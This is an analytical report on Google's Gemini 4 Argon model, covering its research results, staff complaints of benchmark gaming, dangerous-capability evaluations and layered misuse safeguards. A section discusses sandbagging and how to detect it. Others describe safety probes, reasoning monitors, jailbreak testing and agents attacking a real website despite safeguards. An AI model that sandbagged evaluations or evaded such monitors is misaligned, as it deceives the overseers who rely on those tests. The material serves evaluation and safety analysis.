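Hintze reported in *Google Gemini 4 Argon veröffentlicht* that Argon's agents also help researchers reduce the "spacetime" resources quantum programs need, a measure that combines how many qubits a calculation occupies with how long it occupies them. iMagazine gives the example of a routine for the arcsine, the function that converts a sine back into an angle. Argon's version uses less than a hundredth of the resources of the standard CORDIC method. It was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

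*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) probably describes this work, since it covers a verified arcsine routine and discusses CORDIC. It also compares resource use with a second older method, which needs at least 245 qubits and 440,576 T gates, a particularly resource-intensive quantum operation. Multiplying the two gives a resource figure of about 108 million. The paper leaves some parts of the older circuit out of that figure, which favours the older method, but it also acknowledges that better engineering could reduce the method's figure to as little as a third.

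A Lean proof can establish that a circuit computes the right function to the stated precision, but not that the baseline it was compared with was a good one. The factor of 100 therefore depends partly on how much effort had gone into improving CORDIC, and it applies to one routine within a longer calculation.

*Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) uses a related function, the inverse square root, to explain why problems like this suit AI agents well. A designer can trade a simpler formula against a wider range of inputs, or precision in one step against precision in another, with too many combinations to try by hand. If a computer can quickly check each circuit, many agents can search at once and keep only correct results.

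### Fusion and biology

Stellarators are experimental fusion reactors that hold hot plasma in a twisted, ring-shaped magnetic field. Designers want the plasma's pressure to be constant on each of a series of nested surfaces. The mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that a smooth field can meet this condition only if it has a symmetry, such as looking the same all the way round the ring. Stellarators lack that symmetry, so if Grad was right, the smooth fields that designers simulate could only be approximations.

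*Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gave exact counterexamples that can be written in ordinary functions. In one family, every field line winds twice the short way round the ring for each trip the long way. In another, this ratio varies from surface to surface. Exact solutions are useful for testing simulation programs because a programmer can compare the program's output with the right answer at every point.

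Google said that its team, working with Landreman, used Argon to find "a broader class" of counterexamples. The abstract of Landreman's September paper doesn't mention Argon, and the broader class may be a later result. Other researchers were also working on the problem. The proofs in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (2026) come with files checked in Lean. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) credits Landreman's examples and constructs fields in rings tied into any knot. Anyone can therefore check the mathematics, but it is unclear how much of it Argon contributed.

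The biology results are harder to assess. Google scientists used Argon to design serine esterases, enzymes that break a common type of chemical bond, and laboratory tests confirmed that five new designs worked. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* doesn't give the number tested, so readers can't work out the success rate, and it doesn't compare the enzymes' activity with that of natural ones. Outside Google, researchers at Gamow Labs used Argon to locate a rearranged chromosome that routine software had missed for years, but one case isn't enough to tell how often Argon raises false alarms.

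### Robotics

Google published two robotics results with the October release. Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of questions about physical scenes, such as where an object is or what a robot should do next. The second test involved controlling a robot, which is harder than answering such questions.

In that test, Argon watched a video of a person playing cornhole, a game in which players throw small bags at a hole in a board. It wrote code for a simulation, worked out how the robot's joints should move, and produced a program to control them. The robot, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo, then sank seven throws in a row.

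Google's summary doesn't give the total number of throws. If the robot made only those seven, its true success rate is very probably above 65%, because a less accurate robot would hit all seven less than 5% of the time. If they were the best streak from a longer session, they are much weaker evidence, since a robot that hits half the time has about a 30% chance of seven straight hits somewhere in 100 throws. A fixed board is also an easy target for a machine that can repeat a movement precisely, so moving the board between throws would make the test harder.

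## Reports from customers, reviewers and Google staff

Bloomberg reported on 30 September that some people inside Google found Argon weaker in real work than its benchmark scores suggested. Google said this was inaccurate. At least two people made the complaint, all anonymously. That is too few to show what most users thought, but other evidence supports parts of the complaint, especially on programming and visual design.

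### Where customers use Argon

Argon works most independently in Antigravity, where a developer describes a job and agents edit the files and run the program. Google demonstrated Antigravity 2.0 at I/O in May, four months before it announced Argon, so the demonstration isn't evidence of what Argon can do. On stage, more than ninety agents working in parallel built the framework of an operating system in about half a day, according to the small website penchan-co.pages.dev.

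爱范儿's *Gemini 4新模型曝光！内部口碑直逼Opus 5.5，谷歌已实现RSI？* (2026) reported that, shortly before the general release, a test version of Antigravity offered Argon with context windows of 256,000, 512,000 or 900,000 tokens. The two larger settings used up a customer's allowance about 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast as the smallest. If Google kept these options, customers who report on Argon in Antigravity may have used different context windows. On a big project, an agent with the smallest window has to drop earlier material sooner, and its user may blame the model for forgetting.

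GitLab Duo offers Argon to programming teams that don't use Google's tools. GitLab's software stores a company's code and manages its review and testing, and Duo adds AI that can explain code and write and review changes. The customer's administrators decide which models their developers can use. GitLab sells Duo, so its praise for a model offered there is advertising unless it includes measurements.

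AI Mode in Search breaks a question into several searches and writes an answer from the pages it finds. Google says AI Mode has more than a billion users, but only paying subscribers can use Argon there, so the figure reflects how widely Google can distribute a model and is not evidence that people like Argon. Subscribers can also choose Argon in the Gemini app, where Google advertises "frontier reasoning and agentic coding".

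### What Bloomberg's sources said

The fullest account of Bloomberg's story is by 鲍, in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*. 凤凰网 adds some details about the people who defended the model. The sources had different standing and made different claims:

| Who | What they said |
|---|---|
| People with direct knowledge of the work | Argon did well on benchmarks but less well in employees' real work, and struggled with some programming tasks |
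| Two people familiar with Gemini 4 | Argon seemed to suffer from "benchmaxxing" |
| One person with inside knowledge | It was weak at front-end design |
| One person with inside knowledge | It was strong at tasks such as extracting information from video, and competitive in security |
| One Google employee familiar with the model's development | Most people at Google agreed that it was a frontier model, and it did not struggle with messy, real programming tasks |

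Benchmaxxing means putting high test scores ahead of a useful product. Laboratories are tempted to do it because customers often choose models by their scores. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, compared the scores to a child's SAT results, which he said don't translate into real-world performance. His comparison applies to the whole industry. Surge AI sells human-made data and evaluations, so he has a commercial reason to play down automatic tests.

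The rows of the table may overlap. The person who criticised front-end design could be one of the two who spoke of benchmaxxing, so there may be only two critics in the story. People described as "familiar with Gemini 4" also may not have used the model for their own work.

Thousands of Google employees were using Argon by then. If 3,000 had tried it and only 1% were disappointed, a reporter could still have found 30 people to complain. A reporter could also have found people to defend it even if few employees liked it. Bloomberg also reported a wider split, with some employees expecting Gemini 4 to trail Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra in some areas and others believing that Google had caught up. It isn't known how many held each view.

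Schoon (2026) covered the dispute for 9to5Google the next day in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*. Google had told Bloomberg that the claims about weak programming were inaccurate and referred the publication to remarks by Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind. He had said he was encouraged by the model's performance and certain that Google was at the frontier.

Kavukcuoglu made those remarks at a conference the week before, where he also said the release was near, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. He was therefore not answering the published complaints. His confidence in his team is also weak evidence about whether the model can design a good web page.

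### Evidence for the complaints

Google's own benchmarks support the complaint about programming. Argon trailed by about ten points on two of the four coding tests in Google's table. Employees who preferred a rival for some long technical jobs may have noticed the same weakness. Google can fairly dispute that Argon is bad at programming in general, but it would contradict its own table if it denied that Argon is weak at any kind of programming.

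This makes benchmaxxing a less convincing explanation, because the term implies that a model does better on tests than at work, and Argon's coding scores were already uneven. Those scores alone can't show whether Google prepared the model for some tests more than others.

Automatic tests often miss the kind of problem described in the front-end complaint. The front end is the part of a program that people see and use, such as page layout, menus and buttons. A test can click a button and check that an order goes through, but it can't easily detect that the button is hard to find or that the page looks cluttered. A model can therefore score well at building applications and still produce ones that a designer would reject.

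Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness in its simulated business projects, where Argon's reports got much lower ratings for presentation than for analysis. Reports and websites both depend on arranging information for a reader, so this result makes the front-end complaint, which came from one person, more believable.

The praise in Bloomberg's story also fits the test results. Argon had the best score so far on a test of questions about long videos and tied for first place on one on repairing security flaws. People who only wanted to criticize the model would have had little reason to mention its strengths.

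### Employees' views of Argon and Carbon

Ten days after Bloomberg's report, Business Insider published a more favourable one, based on conversations with Google employees and internal messages. Yang Jingli summarises it in *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？* (杨, 2026). Staff had given early versions of Argon mostly positive reviews, but one employee thought that an early version trailed the best models on some programming tasks and felt closer to Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model.

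The two reports are compatible, because a generally good model can disappoint people on particular tasks. Both include someone who found the model behind on programming. They differ on how common that view was, but neither could measure this.

Business Insider also reported that Google had tested several versions of Gemini 4 under the internal names Argon, Barium and Carbon, and that the one it released as Argon was called "Barium-B" internally. This makes it hard to tell which version any staff report from before the release describes. An employee who complained about "Argon" in September may have used a version that customers never got. Employees also worked in Jetski, Google's internal counterpart to Antigravity, and differences between the two programs could make the same model seem better or worse.

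Releasing whichever version scores highest on a benchmark can inflate the reported score. Suppose three versions are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about four points. The highest score will then be about 3.4 points too high on average, even if nobody trained the model for the test. That is nearly as large as Argon's lead on DeepSWE. The effect is smaller if the developer compares the versions on many tests or repeats the tests. Google has not disclosed how it chose Barium-B.

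According to the same article, some employees were already using Carbon and thought it was about as good at programming as Claude Opus 5.5, though one of them said it needed more testing. Eighteen days later, Franzen reported that Carbon was substantially better than Argon at coding and knowledge work, and just ahead of Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the same company's index for coding agents, Carbon was three points behind Opus 5.5.

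The employees were therefore roughly right about Carbon, which is a reason to take staff impressions of Argon seriously too. But this is only one successful prediction from a few people, and employees who were wrong about Carbon may never have spoken to a reporter.

### Reasons for staff to complain or defend

Some Google employees were voicing discontent before they saw Argon. In July, half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees said low morale was contributing to delayed releases, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Staff elsewhere in the company mocked its AI products on an internal message board, and 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes dozens of their jokes. One, about the products shown at I/O, used the word "slop" and received more than 100 thumbs up.

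Unhappy employees may be quicker to notice a new model's faults and to tell a reporter about them. But the low morale could also result from working with tools that were worse than the competition, so it is no reason to dismiss the complaints. Employees who defended Argon had interests too, since those who helped develop the model have a stake in its reputation and many Google employees own shares in its parent company.

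The most informative staff account is a signed post by three Google employees who used Argon to speed up the Agent Development Kit. They rejected most of the model's ideas, and they published their prompts and its mistakes so that readers can check the account. Although the post was publicity for Argon, it supports a mixed view of the model's programming ability.

### Reviews from outside Google

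Most outside reviewers had only four weeks with Argon before they could switch to Carbon.

Real Python, a website that teaches the Python programming language, tested Argon with five small tasks. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Argon Draws a Python Reading a Book* calls the comparison informal. Every model gets the same prompts, without a system prompt, the standing instructions that developers normally add. The tasks look for habits that matter in everyday programming:

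- Write a program that draws a python reading a book. The model has to place every line and shape through code, and the reviewers keep whatever picture comes out.
- Write a small command-line tool. The reviewers check how modern the code is, for example whether it uses `Path.walk()`, which Python has had only since version 3.12.
- Answer a question about Python releases, which shows whether the model's knowledge is up to date.
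- Add a small option to a program. A good answer changes only what it has to.
- Respond to a request that involves a made-up function. A careful model points out that the function doesn't exist, and a careless one writes code that can't run.

Argon's drawing program worked and drew the snake with its book. The small-option task is more relevant to paying customers, because unnecessary changes take time to review and can break other code. It tests for the same kind of fault that Google's engineers found in their first run on the Agent Development Kit.

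Five short tasks can't settle the dispute over how well Argon writes code. Bloomberg's sources were describing real work at Google, where a change may involve many files and decisions made over years. Small samples can also miss occasional faults. If a model invents a function in one of every five answers, a tester who asks one question has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and a tester who asks five has about a 33% chance.

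Two weeks after the release, Eric Hal Schwartz asked in TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon just landed in the Gemini model picker* why an average user would need a model built to work through millions of lines of code. He thought Argon was "a little much" for help with an email. Someone who mainly writes emails may notice no improvement over a cheaper model, even if Argon is much better at hard problems.

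Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses such as vending machines, also evaluated Argon. Nacer (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon relance le débat sur la fiabilité des benchmarks*, reported on 2 October that this evaluation raised further questions about the model's behaviour in realistic situations. These questions are separate from the quality of its code, since an agent can write excellent software and still run a business badly.

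### A blind comparison on real work

User reports can reveal a fault, but they can't easily show how common it is or whether a rival model would have done better on the same task. People usually know which model they are using, and its reputation can influence what they notice. Experienced users can also misjudge their own results. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

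A blind comparison could settle most of the argument about Argon. Several companies would each supply jobs they already needed done on their own private code, such as bug fixes, changes to old programs and new web pages. They would finalize the list before anyone saw a model's answer.

Argon and a rival such as Astra would then do every job with the same agent program, tools and spending limit. The organisers would remove the models' names and put the two answers in random order. The engineers responsible for the code would choose which answer they would rather accept and record how long they needed to make it usable. For front-end jobs, they would use the finished page as well as read the code. At the end, they would guess which model wrote each answer. If they guessed right much more often than chance, the blinding would have failed.

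The number of jobs depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. If engineers prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 jobs would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a 55% preference would take nearly 800. Running 800 jobs on Argon would cost about $6,100, based on the $7.68 per task that Artificial Analysis measured at the model's current price. The engineers' time would cost far more, as they would need 400 hours if each comparison took half an hour.

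A loss for Argon wouldn't prove benchmaxxing, because Argon could simply be worse at programming. The organisers would also have to run both models on public benchmarks of similar work, with the same agent program. Bloomberg's sources would be right about the gap between tests and real work if Argon did clearly worse on the private jobs than those scores predicted while its rival did not, and wrong if Argon did about as well as predicted.

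Google can run such a comparison at any time, since it has the model. Outsiders who use the developer API must collect Argon's answers by 14 December but can judge them later.

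## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the upper threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework, for biological weapons and for cyberattacks. Argon solved all 12 of Google's simulated end-to-end cyberattacks, while the previous generation solved five. It also produced measurable gains over web search in two biological scenarios. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google ruled out even the lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), with "reasonable confidence". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the public on 13 October, the day of the general release.

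| Area | Lower threshold (TCL) | Upper threshold (CCL) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ruled out with "reasonable confidence" | Ruled out |
| Cyber attacks | None exists | Not ruled out |
| Harmful manipulation | None exists | Probably not reached |

Two of these entries follow from the others. The model may be above the upper threshold for biological weapons, so it may also be above the lower one. It is below the lower threshold for chemical weapons, so it must also be below the upper one. The entry for manipulation is inferred from how Google tested its safeguards.

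### What "cannot rule out" means

"Reached" would mean that the evidence shows Argon is above the threshold, while "cannot rule out" means that Argon could be above or below it. Suppose the threshold were a 30% rise in attackers' success. If tests put a model's effect between 10% and 40%, the developer could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A range of 35% to 60% would confirm it, and a range of 5% to 20% would rule it out.

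Google's real thresholds have no such number. The CCLs for weapons and cyber attacks refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so Google has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed with the model's help and how much damage they would do. Because the decision depends on these estimates, experts who accept the same test scores could still disagree about whether the model has reached a threshold.

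The framework's rules for accepting a risk don't mention uncertain cases. Google DeepMind requires safeguards and a safety case when an assessment indicates that a model has reached a CCL. Read literally, these requirements might not apply to a model that has only possibly reached the CCL, which would exempt the models whose danger is hardest to judge.

Anthropic faced the same question in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached ASL-3, a level in the company's safety rules, and released it with the safeguards for that level. Google appears to have done much the same with Argon. Google DeepMind's safety report includes tests of the safeguards against cyber attacks and CBRN weapons.

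Treating the CCL as reached has no effect on most use inside the company. For misuse risks, the framework requires an acceptable remaining risk only before external deployment. Google could therefore let thousands of employees use Argon in September whether or not the model had reached the CCL. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders.

The duty to protect the model's weights is also flexible. Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for both thresholds, which may include identity checks on staff with sensitive access, a search of the training data for tampering, and a team that looks for intruders around the clock. Google can instead decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

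A cautious verdict gives Google little reason to spend months finding out whether Argon is just below the threshold or far above it, if the safeguards would be the same either way. The difference would matter a great deal if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights.

### Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The CBRN thresholds concern people with low to medium resources, who would probably gain more from a model's help than a state weapons programme with its own experts would. The comparison with web search matters because Google DeepMind counts only the harm a model adds relative to a world without generative AI. Under this standard, a model that repeats information anyone could already find online adds no danger.

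Researchers call the added help a model gives "uplift". In a typical uplift study, some participants work on a task with the model and others with a search engine. Experts then grade the answers without knowing which group produced them. The second group must not get help from AI, which is harder to arrange than it was a few years ago because search engines, including Google's, now show answers generated by language models.

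Argon's measurable gains in two biological scenarios are a reason for concern, but they may be small, since a study with enough participants can detect even a slight improvement. A better answer on a written task is also far from a working weapon, because laboratory work can fail for reasons that no written test covers. But a model might help at several stages of a project, and a test of one stage would miss the combined effect.

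The gains also don't show how much danger Argon added, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already available. A user might do much better with Argon than with web search but no better than with a rival model. The comparison with rival models doesn't affect the threshold, but Google can consider it when it weighs the remaining risk.

For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google had to support a negative finding, which is hard to do with a small study. Suppose half of the participants can complete a task with web search. With 50 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the model raises the success rate to about 77%. The study would often miss a rise from 50% to 65%, even though a rise of that size could matter in practice.

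A developer can make up for this with other evidence. Google DeepMind used "additional static evaluations" in the CBRN chapter. Static tests are fixed sets of questions, so a developer can run thousands of them cheaply. They measure what a model knows better than how much it would help a person. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge probably can't help much, but one that has it still might not be useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

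"Reasonable confidence" is therefore a judgement based on several imperfect kinds of evidence. An error would be most serious for radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's jailbreak tests cover chemical as well as biological harm, so Argon's protection against chemical misuse does not depend entirely on the finding that the model is below the threshold.

### The simulated cyberattacks

Google measures the cyber threat by how far AI could reduce the cost of an attack. According to its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it studied several high-impact attacks with experts, who first estimated the cost of every step.

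How much an attacker saves depends on which step the model makes cheaper. If a step accounts for 60% of an attack's cost, making it 90% cheaper cuts the total by 54%. If the step accounts for only 5%, the same improvement cuts the total by 4.5%. A model can therefore be excellent at one hacking skill without making attacks much cheaper, because the attacker still has to pay experts for the other steps.

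An end-to-end test shows whether the model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without those experts. A failure at any stage can stop the attack. Argon succeeded in all 12 simulations. If its chance of success on such tasks were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

The improvement over the previous generation's five is also unlikely to be luck. If both models faced the same 12 tasks, their results differed on seven, and Argon solved all seven. If the models were equally good, the chance of all seven differences favouring Argon would be 1 in 128.

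The jump from five to 12 may still exaggerate the change in skill. In a ten-step attack, a model that completes each step 92% of the time succeeds overall about 43% of the time, close to the older generation's result. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step by six percentage points can thus nearly double the number of completed attacks, which is what matters to a defender.

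Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. Google released its next flagship about eight months later and could not rule out that this model had reached the CCL.

Argon's perfect score doesn't show how large the risk is, because the test was too easy to reveal Argon's limit. Argon might have failed a slightly harder simulation or solved much harder ones. Google describes cybersecurity as one of Carbon's particular strengths, but the test can't show whether Carbon is more dangerous than Argon, because 12 is the highest possible score.

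Simulations can also be easier than real networks, because they may have no staff watching for intruders and their designers often leave a way in so that the test has a solution. On a real network, the attacker doesn't know whether a way in exists, and a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Twelve completed simulations do not prove that Argon could break into a well-defended company, which is one reason "cannot rule out" is a fairer description than "reached".

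*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Google's statement that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Nobody had planted the flaw for a test, so this is one public sign of ability outside the simulations. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and a single discovery doesn't show how many programs Argon searched without finding anything.

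### Harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind defines the manipulation threshold by a model's influence on a person over the course of their interactions, so one persuasive answer is not enough to meet it.

A change of mind is harder to measure than the success of a cyberattack. Researchers usually have volunteers talk to a model instructed to influence them, then compare their beliefs and choices with those of volunteers who read ordinary material or had no conversation. For ethical reasons, researchers can't try to talk people into ruining themselves, so they use milder choices, such as how to divide a small sum of money. A model that changes those choices might have more or less influence when the stakes are high.

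To have an 80% chance of detecting a small shift in the share of people who hold a view, such as from 50% to 52%, a study needs about 9,800 people in each group. Across ten million people, a shift of that size would change 200,000 minds, which could decide a close election. It might still fall short of the CCL, because the definition requires a model to change beliefs "substantially".

These difficulties may explain why the CCL assessment for manipulation takes up about 11 pages of the report by Google DeepMind, and the one for cyber attacks only about two. Argon probably fell below the manipulation threshold, judging by the report's chapter on misuse safeguards, which covers only cyber attacks and CBRN weapons. If Google had been unable to rule out the manipulation threshold as well, the framework's logic implies that it would have tested safeguards against manipulation too.

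Google calls the research behind this threshold "nascent", so a finding that a model is below it deserves less weight than a similar finding on nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind also argues against more expensive protection of the weights by assuming that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than harm from other kinds of misuse and that society could defend itself. This assumption is plausible for a year-long campaign but less so for one in the last days before a vote.

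### Whether Argon held back

A model that recognises a safety test might do badly on purpose, which researchers often call sandbagging. It could learn to do this without an elaborate plan. For example, training might teach it to avoid displaying dangerous knowledge, and it might do so by giving wrong answers instead of refusing.

Researchers can look for sandbagging in several ways:

- They can read the chain of thought for signs that the model knows it is in a test or is choosing a wrong answer. This fails if the model doesn't write down its reasons.
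- They can compare its results on dangerous questions with its results on harmless ones of similar difficulty. A large, unexplained gap is suspicious.
- They can train the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score then jumps across the whole subject, it probably had the knowledge already.
- They can look for scores that are too low. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each gets about 25 right. If it gets only ten, it almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

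Sandbagging could undermine the negative findings on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on manipulation, because a model that deliberately underperformed on those tests would look safer than it is. It doesn't cast doubt on the cyber result, because Argon solved every task, or on the biological result, because Google already assumes that Argon may be above the threshold.

The section on deliberate underperformance in Google DeepMind's report is less than a page long and is in the CBRN chapter, which contains most of those negative findings. The manipulation chapter has no such section, although a model that understands the purpose of a manipulation test could also deliberately underperform on it. Google examined Argon's stealth and situational awareness separately, as part of its assessment of loss of control.

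A model can also underperform because the testers didn't give it enough help. Google DeepMind concedes that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them, and says its tests therefore have to be conservative. A criminal group needs only one method that works, and it can keep trying after Google's tests end.

### "Google's own exam"

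Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told InfoWorld that the cyber result was "a score on Google's own exam". Google chose the tasks, ran the model and decided what counted as success, so the score alone doesn't show how Argon compares with a rival or how it would do against a real company's defences.

But a high score here, unlike one in a sales table, brings extra duties and publicity about a dangerous product, so Google had a reason to prefer a lower one. Google also had a reason to welcome a high score, since it was selling Argon to cyber defenders, who want a model that understands attacks. The result is credible as a warning, but it is a weak measure of how much better Argon is than other models.

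Gogia was discussing the cyber results, but his objection applies with more force to results in other areas, such as chemistry and manipulation. When Google finds that Argon is below a threshold, it avoids the duties that come with reaching it. An easy cyber test would have made Argon look more dangerous, but a badly designed test in one of these other areas could have made it look safer.

Independent external safety tests could answer the objection, and Google DeepMind's chapters on CBRN, cyber and manipulation each have about a page on them. To find dangers that Google overlooked, the testers have to design their own tasks, because rerunning Google's can only confirm its scoring. They also need a version of the model without safeguards, or they may measure how often it refuses rather than what it can do. If their results appear only in Google's report, readers have to trust Google's summary.

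A writer made a similar complaint about an earlier model, Gemini 3. On the page for Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post about its safety framework, the writer asked why Google had not named its external testers. The writer suggested that known institutions could confirm the basic facts on release day and publish their detailed findings later. This would take little effort, and readers would learn whether the testers agreed with Google's verdict.

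The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own tests of advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network so far, one of a series that it built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company, and its designers did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

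This resolves some general doubts about simulated attacks, because the models found routes that the designers had not built in, but it doesn't show how good Argon is. Argon tied with Astra at repairing security flaws but trailed it on two of Google's hardest technical tests, which require the same kind of persistence as a long attack. AISI switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

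On 1 December, AISI said it expected to test models from other laboratories. A Zero Energy result for Argon would be the most direct reply to Gogia, but AISI would need Google's help to test the model without safeguards. Once Google withdraws Argon on 15 December, AISI would need that help to test it at all.

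## Safeguards against misuse and early access for cyber defenders

The public version of Argon has several layers of safeguards, which Google needed because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous if used by hackers or people seeking biological weapons. Outside testers who attacked the biological safeguards unlocked less than 1% of the sub-tasks. Cyber defenders vetted through Google's Fairwind Program can use a version without the restrictions on hacking, and some of them got Argon 13 days before the general release. This led to some useful repairs, but 13 days is a short time to fix software, so the value of the head start depends largely on how well the public version's safeguards hold.

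### The layers of protection

Google combines several checks that use different evidence, because no single check can reliably tell people who intend harm from those who don't. A student, a doctor and a poisoner can all ask the same question about a toxin, and a request for hacking code can come from an attacker or from the network's owner.

| Layer | When it works | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
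| Training | Whenever the model answers | Openly dangerous requests, such as one for code that exploits a flaw |
| Screening, usually by smaller models | Before the answer | Requests that look dangerous only beside earlier messages |
| Probes inside the model | While the model reads the request | Dangerous requests in innocent wording |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | While the model works | Tasks that turn harmful partway through |
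| Action against accounts | Afterwards | People who keep trying, or who spread a project over many conversations |

In *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello*, a summary of Dragan and Popa's post, Colantuoni (2026) describes the three middle layers, which work in real time. Google DeepMind's safety report also covers training and account enforcement.

Argon learned from examples to refuse harmful requests, so it may not refuse an unusual one. A separate screening model helps because wording that gets past Argon won't necessarily get past a second model with a different task.

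Probes are small detectors that read the long lists of numbers a model produces for each token as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe to recognise the patterns that accompany a dangerous topic. A filter that looks only at the text may miss the purpose of an innocently worded request. But Argon has to identify what the request is about to give a useful answer, and a probe looks for signs of that in the numbers. Probes also need little extra computation, since the model calculates the numbers anyway.

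Monitoring during the response matters more for Argon than for older models because Argon can work for hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run. An agent might start by testing its user's website and then move on to another company's server. A check of the original request would have found nothing wrong, but a monitor can stop the agent before its next command.

Several layers of safeguards are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they miss the same requests. If three checks each missed 10% of dangerous requests and their errors were unrelated, one dangerous request in 1,000 would get past all three. But if 5% of dangerous requests were disguised well enough to get past every check, at least 50 in 1,000 would get through.

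Stricter checks also stop more legitimate work. A screen that wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000 would block 10,000 a day on a service that receives ten million of them daily. Security professionals would probably suffer most, because much of their work looks like an attack.

### How Google and outsiders tested the safeguards

Google DeepMind tested the safeguards for coverage and adversarial robustness. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards respond to dangerous requests across all harmful topics, because a model might refuse every question about one toxin but answer the same questions about another that its developers forgot. Adversarial robustness tests check whether the safeguards still work when someone tries to get past them with a jailbreak.

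Colantuoni reported that Argon blocks more prompts about CBRN weapons than earlier models did. This is an improvement only if the additional prompts it blocks are dangerous. A model that refused every chemistry question would score perfectly on this measure but be useless to chemists, so interpreting the result also requires knowing the share of harmless questions the model refuses.

Google DeepMind looks at how severe a jailbreak is as well as how robust its safeguards are. A jailbreak that gets one vague answer is a minor problem, but one that works on every question for anyone who copies it can disable a safeguard until the developer fixes it.

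Teams inside and outside Google attacked the safeguards before the general release, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google gave the most publicity to the result of the external biological test, in which testers unlocked less than 1% of the sub-tasks.

In tests of this kind, experts typically divide the work towards a biological weapon into small tasks and try to get the protected model to help with each one. The percentage is the share of these sub-tasks they unlocked, not the share of attempts that worked. A tester could fail 99 times on a sub-task, succeed once, and still add one to the total. Google's 0.7% for hidden instructions is a share of attacks, so the two numbers are not comparable.

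If the testers had unlocked nothing, Google would probably have said so. If they unlocked even one sub-task, there must have been more than 100 sub-tasks in total, since one in 100 is exactly 1%.

The figure does not show whether an attacker would need help with the unlocked sub-tasks, which is the most important question. Suppose a project has 200 sub-tasks and a trained biologist can already do 199. Unlocking the last one would count as only 0.5%, but it would let the biologist complete the project. Unlocking a sub-task that anyone could look up in a textbook would count the same and add no danger.

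How much the result means also depends on who the testers were and how long they worked, which *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* doesn't report. A few days of attempts by people new to jailbreaks would mean much less than months of work by specialists. Still, the result is better evidence than a refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts, because the testers were trying to make the safeguards fail.

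Safeguards against misuse also don't cover every way a model can do harm. In November, the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reported that about 40 Argon agents attacked a research institute's real website in an experiment by the safety company Trajectory Labs, even though the API's safeguards were on.

### The Fairwind Program

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September, after its July pilot with 3.5 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026) reported more than 650 partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. At the time, partners received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, an agent that looks for flaws, then writes and checks fixes.

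Google gives priority to three groups:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, telephone networks, energy companies and banks
- companies whose software millions of other people depend on

An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team. Google checks its security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Once admitted, the organisation may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams (penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission). It must track which employees use the model, require a login method that resists phishing, and agree not to share or resell its access.

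In return, partners can do work that the public version may refuse. Google permits three kinds of "dual-use" task, which can serve attack or defence:

- simulating an attack on a system with permission
- taking a program apart to learn how it works
- analysing malicious software

A request to simulate a break-in looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. The early access program therefore relies on knowing who the user is, whereas the public safeguards have to work from the request itself.

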